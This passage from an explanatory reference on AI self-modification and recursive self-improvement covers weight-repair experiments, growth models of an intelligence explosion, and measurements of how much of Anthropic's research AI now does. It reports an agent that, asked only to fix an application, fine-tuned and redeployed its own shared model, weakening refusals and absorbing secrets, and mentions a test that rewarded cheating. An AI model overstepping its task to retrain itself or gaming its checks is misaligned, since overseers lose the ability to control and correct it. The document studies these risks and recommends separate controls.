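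The repair experiment is a fairer comparison, because all four models had the same tools and limits. The researchers made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the typical spread of its weights. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The 27B model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model then capped every unusually large weight in the damaged matrix and in 19 others.

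The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems. The repaired copy solved 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair also raised accuracy on tasks with images, which the model had not used in its tests, from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. None of the smaller models repaired its copy. The 9B model's code printed a number that revealed the fault, but the model didn't mention it.

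The successful repair included 19 unnecessary changes that did a lot of harm, since the copy solved 55% of the problems when the researchers capped only the damaged matrix. Noise at 60 times the usual spread hardly affected the model's answers, so the researchers used a fault large enough to stand out in a simple statistic. An engineer with a saved copy of the weights would just restore it, so the experiment matters more as evidence that a model can find a cause inside a network, change it and check the result.

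All of these tests measure mathematics or image tasks, so they can't show whether an edit also changed other behavior, such as what a model refuses to do. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate each self-edited model for safety and confirm it before anyone uses it.

### A coding agent that replaced its own model

In SEAL and the weight-editing sessions, researchers asked their models to produce updates. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed its model without being asked. Irregular ran two instances of a model with openly available weights. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded their weights from the same place.

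The application was meant to translate plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, it should have turned a request for a new column, equal to the rating minus 1.09, into a one-line kelp command. At first the application got none of the held-out requests right, as we would expect, because kelp didn't exist when the model was trained.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. Irregular didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, tests and training tools, as well as the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model. The agent decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced it. The application and every later instance of the coding agent received the new weights.

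Training the model was a sensible engineering fix, since the model lacked information about kelp and training is a standard way to add it. But a smaller repair would often be better. If the agent had a manual for kelp, it could add the relevant pages to the application's instructions. That change would affect only the application, and an engineer could undo it by deleting the added text.

The agents' surroundings strongly affected whether they proposed fine-tuning. Access to weights and training tools made them more likely to propose it, while a clear way to fix the application's own code made them less likely to. The model's ability also mattered, with capable models proposing fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the project's files suggested it.

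Irregular found that agents completed the full update less reliably than they proposed it. This is unsurprising, because the agent has to collect examples, choose settings, run the training, save the result in the right format and restart the service. If an agent succeeded at each of these five steps 80% of the time, it would complete all five only 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete all five 77% of the time. A moderate improvement in general coding skill could therefore make completed updates much more common.

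### Lost refusals and absorbed secrets

The agent's training changed the model's knowledge of kelp, and Irregular showed that self-modification could also remove a refusal the model had learned. It also showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

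The lost refusal is probably a form of forgetting. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a model on 2,000 requests and their correct kelp translations. Every example rewards the model for doing what the user asks, so training can weaken its refusals without anyone intending it. A test on new kelp requests would show a large improvement but not the damage, because the model should not refuse any of those requests.

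Information in weights is also harder to control than information in files. Suppose the agent trains on a customer's support messages, one of which contains a password. A database can limit who may read that message, and an administrator can delete it. Once the password is in the weights, anyone using a service that runs on the model might be able to extract it. Deleting the original message would not remove the password from the weights, so the company would have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it without the message.

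The setup favored self-modification. Irregular gave a single agent the weights, the training tools and permission to deploy, and tested it on a fault caused by the model's own lack of knowledge. A company that rents its language model from a developer usually can't reproduce this, because its agents can't access the weights. The risk is greater for companies that run open models themselves and use one model for several jobs to save money. Irregular argues that this is becoming more common.

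### When retraining becomes self-modification

The agent in Irregular's experiment used the same kinds of tools that a company's engineers use. It didn't need a theory of its own mind or a new method for editing weights. The agent made the decisions that people normally make, which turned a human-run pipeline into autonomous self-modification.

Fireworks AI offers customers an agent that falls between offline retraining and autonomous self-modification. It can carry out most of a fine-tuning project from a written request. It inspects the data, proposes settings, estimates the cost and presents one plan for approval before it spends anything. It then trains the model, tests it on held-out data and deploys it.

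| Decision | Ordinary retraining | Fireworks AI's agent | Irregular's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | People, or a rule they wrote | The customer | The agent |
| What data to use | People, or a rule they wrote | The customer, after the agent inspects it | The agent |
| Which settings to use | People, or a fixed search | The agent, with the customer's approval | The agent |
| Whether to deploy | People, or a fixed test | The agent, under the approved plan | The agent |
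| Which model changes | The one in the product | The customer's model | The one in the product and in the agent |

In all three columns, a standard training program computes the new weights. What differs is who chooses the update and puts it into effect.

A Fireworks AI customer approves a plan, not the finished weights. This may be enough for a narrow task, since the plan shows the data and settings, and the new model serves only the customer's product. But nobody can tell from the plan whether the trained model will stop refusing certain requests. If the customer later ran the agent on the new model, the same approval would cover a change to the agent itself.

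Irregular's main recommendation is therefore to have separate controls on whether an agent may change a model at all and on how people evaluate and approve the result. Permission to fix an application shouldn't automatically include permission to train its model, and permission to train shouldn't include permission to deploy. Giving the application its own copy of the weights would also help. The agent could still damage the application by training its model badly, but the next instance of the agent would start with unchanged weights.

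## What would recursive self-improvement require?

Some agents can already rewrite their own code, save notes for later sessions and replace the model they run on. Recursive self-improvement requires a long series of such changes, each making the next one easier or larger. Much of the debate about whether such a series could sustain itself starts from an argument from the 1960s.

### Good's argument

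I. J. Good was a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its best-known form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
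2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it was more likely than not that this machine would be built in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

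The three steps show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon, and the explosion depends on both. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, and each later improvement is half the previous one. The next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and later scores keep rising but never reach 120.

The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like this is true of AI research is an empirical question.

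Good also assumed a more broadly capable machine than necessary. A machine that was good enough at AI research could start the process even if it was terrible at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

### What people mean by the term

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps inventing it. People now use the phrase to mean quite different things.

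In its narrowest use, "recursive self-improvement" means a loop that edits its own software. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the term to agents that keep the same weights and update their memories, skills or harness between tasks. Several systems already do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that nobody has built one yet.

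Others care mainly about speed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

Autonomy and acceleration don't have to occur together. A system could design its successors unaided, yet progress would slow if each one took longer than the last. Progress could also keep speeding up while people still chose the research directions. This makes some forecasts hard to compare. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and a group of skilled forecasters gave 8%. Clark's forecast was about autonomy and the others were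 about speed, so all of them could be reasonable.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, which best fits this reference's definition. A system makes a "recursive gain" if it helps build a new version that is better at the next round of improvement, either because it needs less effort for an equally large step or gets further on the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next, so one agent writing one better agent wouldn't be enough.

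### Which "self" is improving?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An AI company consists of its staff, many copies of its models, testing programs and data centers. If some agents write a faster training program, an engineer approves it and the company uses it to train a new model, it's hard to point to one thing that has improved itself.

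According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can come from people, agents, automated tests and computers working together, rather than from one AI rewriting itself, as long as the improvements from each cycle add to the capacity for the next.

This broad definition works well if the question is how fast AI will improve, but it also covers much older technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. By this definition, the chip industry has been improving itself for decades. AI could differ from chips by doing more of the work of making its own next version. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a framework by researchers in China that grades this on five levels, with people leading most of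 the work at the lower ones.

The boundary between human-directed and autonomous improvement matters more for control, because a company whose engineers choose the goals and approve each release can stop the process. If a program trains and installs its successors without their involvement, there may be no point at which a person can refuse.

### What each round has to achieve

A self-improvement loop can keep going only if its improvements last, whoever takes part in it, because an agent that invents a faster way to run experiments and then discards it begins the next round from the same place. The improvements also have to make the improver better at research. Making a chatbot better at tax questions is useful, but it doesn't speed up the next round. The ignition test of AIDE² for this kind of gain was inconclusive.

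To sustain the loop, AI must also keep improving whatever limits progress. Otherwise, the loop could produce a temporary "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, the total is still just over 50. Overall efficiency can never more than double because the other process still takes 50 units.

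Training a model also takes many skills. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) lists architecture, algorithms, and collecting and selecting data, among others. Judgment about what to try is the skill people most often say models lack. According to Anthropic, its models can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remain much worse at choosing goals. Salvaggio points to a 2026 study in which agents kept pursuing research approaches that had plainly failed.

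Poor judgment about which ideas to test wastes computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month. A researcher whose ideas work 10% of the time gets ten useful results. An agent whose ideas work 2% of the time gets two, even if it can write the code for all 100 in an afternoon.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress is incremental, since ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. If AI does everything except choose the direction, each researcher can guide far more work. This is a convincing argument that progress could accelerate, but it doesn't show that it could continue without researchers to choose the direction.

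### The cost of checking

A self-improvement loop also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The Gödel machine would do this by proof, but practical systems have to run tests, which can use more resources than the agent's actual task.

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang and colleagues measured the "tax" of self-improvement, which is the number of tokens an agent spends on improving itself, including updates that it later rejects. They used two language models and two series of tasks, one with 105 software tasks in seven chains of 15 and the other with 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. An agent could learn from a task only after attempting it and receiving its score.

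Three of the methods test proposed changes by retrying earlier tasks. The simplest method does no such testing. After every four tasks, the language model reads excerpts from its failures and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which stays in its context. The table gives totals for the two models combined, and the numbers of tasks solved are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | What changes | Tasks solved, of 388 | Total tokens (millions) | Checking, as a share of the tax |
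|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 207 | 932 | – |
| Simple note | One note | 225 | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Harness code | 217 | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Stored skills | 210 | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | Harness code | 209 | 2,727 | 93.6% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the tokens used for improvement, not of all tokens. Improvement took roughly two-thirds of all tokens in these three methods, so checking took between 48% and 61% of the total. On one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its old versions and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

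The simple note's lead in accuracy is much weaker evidence than the difference in cost, which is far too large to dismiss as chance. The note solved only eight more tasks than Meta-Harness, which could easily be luck, and Zhang and colleagues tried just one ordering of the tasks.

The short series also make updates that use many tokens look worse than they might elsewhere. On the 89 command-line tasks with one of the models, the agents that Meta-Harness produced used 30 million fewer tokens than the agent with the note, but the improvement process had used 578 million. At that rate, and with no further updates, the savings would equal the tokens used for improvement after about 1,700 tasks. A company with millions of users would reach that number quickly, but a loop that kept replacing its agent after every four tasks would always use more tokens on updates than it saved.

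Smaller improvements also take more tests to confirm. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks. Distinguishing it from a version that solves 60%, with a gap of about two standard errors, takes around 200 tasks for each version. Distinguishing it from one that solves 52% takes around 5,000, which is 25 times as many tasks for a gain one-fifth as large. If the easy improvements come first, each later one adds less and is harder to confirm.

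Skipping the tests saves money but can let harmful changes through, as happened with ELITE. A cheap test can reward cheating, as the marker check in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

### The growth model

Even with cheap and reliable tests, progress would slow if good ideas became hard enough to find. *From Grind to Grasp* cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen in many industries while each unit of effort has achieved less. Economists describe the contest between more effort and harder ideas with a growth model:

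growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work.
- L is the amount of research labor, from people or AI.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labor doubles the growth rate. Researchers who duplicate each other's work push λ down.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same labor can achieve.
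- c is a constant that sets the scale.

When people do all the research, L doesn't respond to A, so growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. Replacing L with A (and absorbing the constants into c) gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends on whether λ is larger than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of A doubles the growth rate by adding labor, but also divides it by 1.74 because ideas become harder to find. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Progress continues, but the tenth doubling takes about three and a half times as long as the first.

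The next table shows how sensitive the outcome is if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure, which comes from recent gains in training efficiency.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until growth is ten times as fast | Increase in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 0.20 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
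| 0.08 | 95% | 75 months | About 3 trillion-fold |
| −0.20 | 115% | Never | – |

The last column is a reason for caution. Software can only become so efficient, because a computer has to do some work to reach any answer. A 370-fold gain in efficiency may be possible, but a three-trillion-fold gain probably isn't. With λ − β at 0.08, the process would therefore run out of possible improvements long before growth became ten times as fast.

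Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency in a finite time for any positive value. At 0.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 35 months. This suggests that the formula stops holding at some point, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It can still be useful for the first few doublings.

### Estimates of λ and β

Researchers usually publish the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth accelerates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range lies entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reviewing earlier estimates, also found the evidence for accelerating growth inconclusive.

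The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average the estimates of Ho and Whitfill to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and the table's 0.39 is the difference between them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a ratio of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4, which gives β = 0.32 and a difference of 0.08. The ratios are fairly close (1.39 and 1.25), but the first set of values implies tenfold faster growth in a year and a half, while the second implies it in more than six years. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

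The data behind these numbers are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting published authors in each field, which misses useful work in neighboring fields. Most estimates are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. They also leave out much of what happens after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

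A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on bigger computers, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop of better AI, more research and still better AI. According to its online version, both this paper and an earlier one from Forethought rely heavily on one set of estimates from 2024.

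The step from A to L is uncertain too. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, whereas if it becomes twice as efficient to train, the company gets better ones. Treating these two gains as equal is a guess that could be wrong in either direction. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has in a week. A million copies of one model may also tend to have the same ideas. Salvaggio compares agents that learn only from one another to a microphone placed too close to its speaker. In the growth model, this overlap in ideas would show up as a low λ.

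### Computing power and data

The growth model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Ten million AI researchers would be much less useful if they had to share the same chips for their experiments.

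How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose researchers can trust an experiment only if it uses 1% of the computing power of the final training run. If the final run grows tenfold, so does each experiment, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion under these conditions.

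One reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that they have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could keep speeding both up. But if experiments have to grow with the final run, an improvement that reduces the compute needed for a test also lets the company train a larger model, which then needs a larger test. A stronger reply is that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better, though nobody knows how far this can go.

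Some algorithms also work well only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. This dependence on computing power could be a permanent feature of AI. It could also exist because companies that expected to have more chips every year had little reason to search for algorithms that work without them.

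Data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In programming and mathematics, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research works this way too, because an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. In biology, a model may have to wait weeks for the result of an experiment.

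The loop could therefore speed up in some fields and barely affect others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that help find better algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. Salvaggio similarly objects that better results on checkable tasks don't imply progress on the other abilities AI would need to improve itself. The objection is fair, but a narrow loop could still be important. For instance, if it produced a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the benefit could spread well beyond programming.

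### The last tenth of the work

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work in 90 of them. The other 10 days go to work AI can't do, such as deciding which results to trust.

| Speed of AI on its share | Length of the project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 10 days | 10 times |

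If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, AI can't make the whole project more than ten times as fast. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the whole "weak links" and argues that growth can accelerate only after the vast majority of them have been automated. Code review could become a weak link. Anthropic expects human review to limit its AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

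The cap could rise, because the people who used to do the other 90% of the work are now free to help with the remaining tenth. If they all could, ten times as many people would be working on it. In the best case they would finish in one day instead of ten, and the cap would rise to a hundredfold. This works for reviewing separate pieces of code, but not for a decision that has to wait for the previous result. In a July 2026 report that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI does all the research.

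Some steps also take time for physical reasons. A large training run can last three months or more. If each new model needs three months of research followed by three months of training, doing the research instantly only halves the cycle. Companies could partly avoid the training delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding faster ways to train.

The share of the work that is not automated can also shrink. A simple forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, summarized in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. If the last 1% stayed at its old speed, the overall speedup could be at most a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. There is little evidence yet on which tasks will be hard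 to automate or how badly they would slow the rest.

A bottleneck can prevent an endless explosion and still allow a very large acceleration. At ten times today's pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Even if bottlenecks prevent the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, society may not have time to adapt.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these influences into a single test, which multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves software, how much software improvements raise AI's capabilities, and how much those gains in capability add to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips.

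For the first link, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort, which requires effort to grow by about 15% per point.

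The observed gain is smaller, at about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models improved by 16 points, and researchers at the company estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is two doublings of productivity, each taking about eight points instead of the 4.5 that the test requires. By this calculation, the loop amplifies progress but can't yet sustain an acceleration on its own.

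The comparison is rough. The fourfold figure is the researchers' own estimate, probably too high, and it refers to a different model from the one that marks the end of the 16 points. If the gain was only twofold, the return was about 4% per point. The return could also have been much higher at the end than the average over the whole period, since the early models helped little and the later ones helped a lot.

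The conclusion also depends on which published estimate is used for the first link. Cunningham and colleagues cite another analysis, which estimates that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough. With the twofold gain in productivity, 9% would again fall short. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether the threshold is far away.

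Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two members of the team, are similarly cautious in a note that shares the paper's title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power and AI that is good only at certain kinds of research. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading, although weak evidence for each obstacle doesn't mean that all of them together are unlikely to matter.

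The paper's economic version of the loop could also relieve some of the shortages. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop is slower because chips and data centers take years to build, and it also depends on outsiders. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

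AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most informative experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

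## How much of AI development do AI systems now do themselves?

By late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the new code at Anthropic and ran many of its experiments, while people still chose most of the goals and decided which results to trust. How close this comes to recursive self-improvement depends on what we measure. Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to how fast models improve. Tests of whether an AI can do research without help are more relevant, though they cover only a few problems. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, so they may not describe other companies.

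### Who writes the code

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its software before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code. Anthropic says the share was over 80% by May 2026. It was over 90% in September, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of typing the code themselves, so each of them produces far more of it.

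| Quarter | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times |

The last figure comes from the securities filing and the others from Anthropic's earlier data. If the filing counts code the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Much of the new code must matter less to research than the old code did, because Anthropic's models didn't start improving 45 times as fast.

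Some of the work AI systems do is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to do this, so the fixes were useful but didn't save it four years of work.

Claude has also become better at difficult programming tasks. Its success rate on the most open-ended ones reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude decides whether a session succeeded, so some sessions counted as successes may contain mistakes that Claude doesn't recognize.

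### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated what the eightfold increase in code meant for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, along with planning experiments, writing and discussing results. A standard economic formula gives

increase in a researcher's output = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher achieves 2.83 times as much. The value of β is a guess, and it matters a lot. At 0.3 the answer is 1.9, and at 0.7 it is 4.3.

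The formula also assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, which Kwa gives several reasons to doubt. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early 2025 METR trial, programmers added about 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and the formula then gives 2.1. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may also write more code than they need because it has become fun.

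After these discounts, Kwa's central guess is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

Even a correct estimate of researchers' productivity gain would overstate how much the company's research speeds up, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows with researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. If all these guesses are right, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and research about 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive.

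### Running experiments

Claude's results are strongest when people have already defined the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is convincing evidence that Claude can run a long series of small experiments, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's own training became 52 times as fast, since its engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from programs that cost millions of dollars to run.

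In another experiment, agents chose their own methods for using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, the strong model would score 64.6 with the researchers' methods and 79.4 with the agents' methods.

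The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing. The extra time hardly weakens the practical result, since a company can run many agents at once. The more serious limits are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

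### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

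Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher chooses well at 900 of 1,000 moments, and a model chooses well at 800 of them, independently of the researcher. At the 100 moments where the researcher chooses badly, the model would choose well about 80 times, so it would win most of these comparisons even though its judgment is worse overall.

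The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 moments, the improvement is about twice the typical error from chance, so Claude's judgment probably improved. But this result doesn't show how much better Claude became at choosing whole projects, as opposed to single steps.

### Leading a quarter of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models counted as "led".

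A quarter of the work can contribute much more or much less than a quarter of the progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest continued at the old speed, all the work would take 74% as long, a 1.35-fold speedup. Claude also helps people do the work they lead faster, which adds to this gain. But if people keep the most important projects for themselves, the 26% could be mostly work that matters little.

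Claude probably took over the easiest work first, and two figures six months apart can't show how much harder the remaining work is. This weakens any forecast based on them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even a straight line through the February and August figures would pass 50% in early 2027 and reach 100% in early 2028.

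### What researchers report

Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the poll question was and how long people spent answering it.

The wording matters because people can work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They estimated that factor at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

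People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The same error is unlikely today, because the tools have improved greatly and people have learned to use them, but the trial shows that people can be confident and wrong. METR (2026) also found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

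### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had a team inside the company that put in as much work as 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave the team free use of its models but didn't pay them.

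METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models improve, which avoids the problem of counting code. It mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, an estimate of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

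| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

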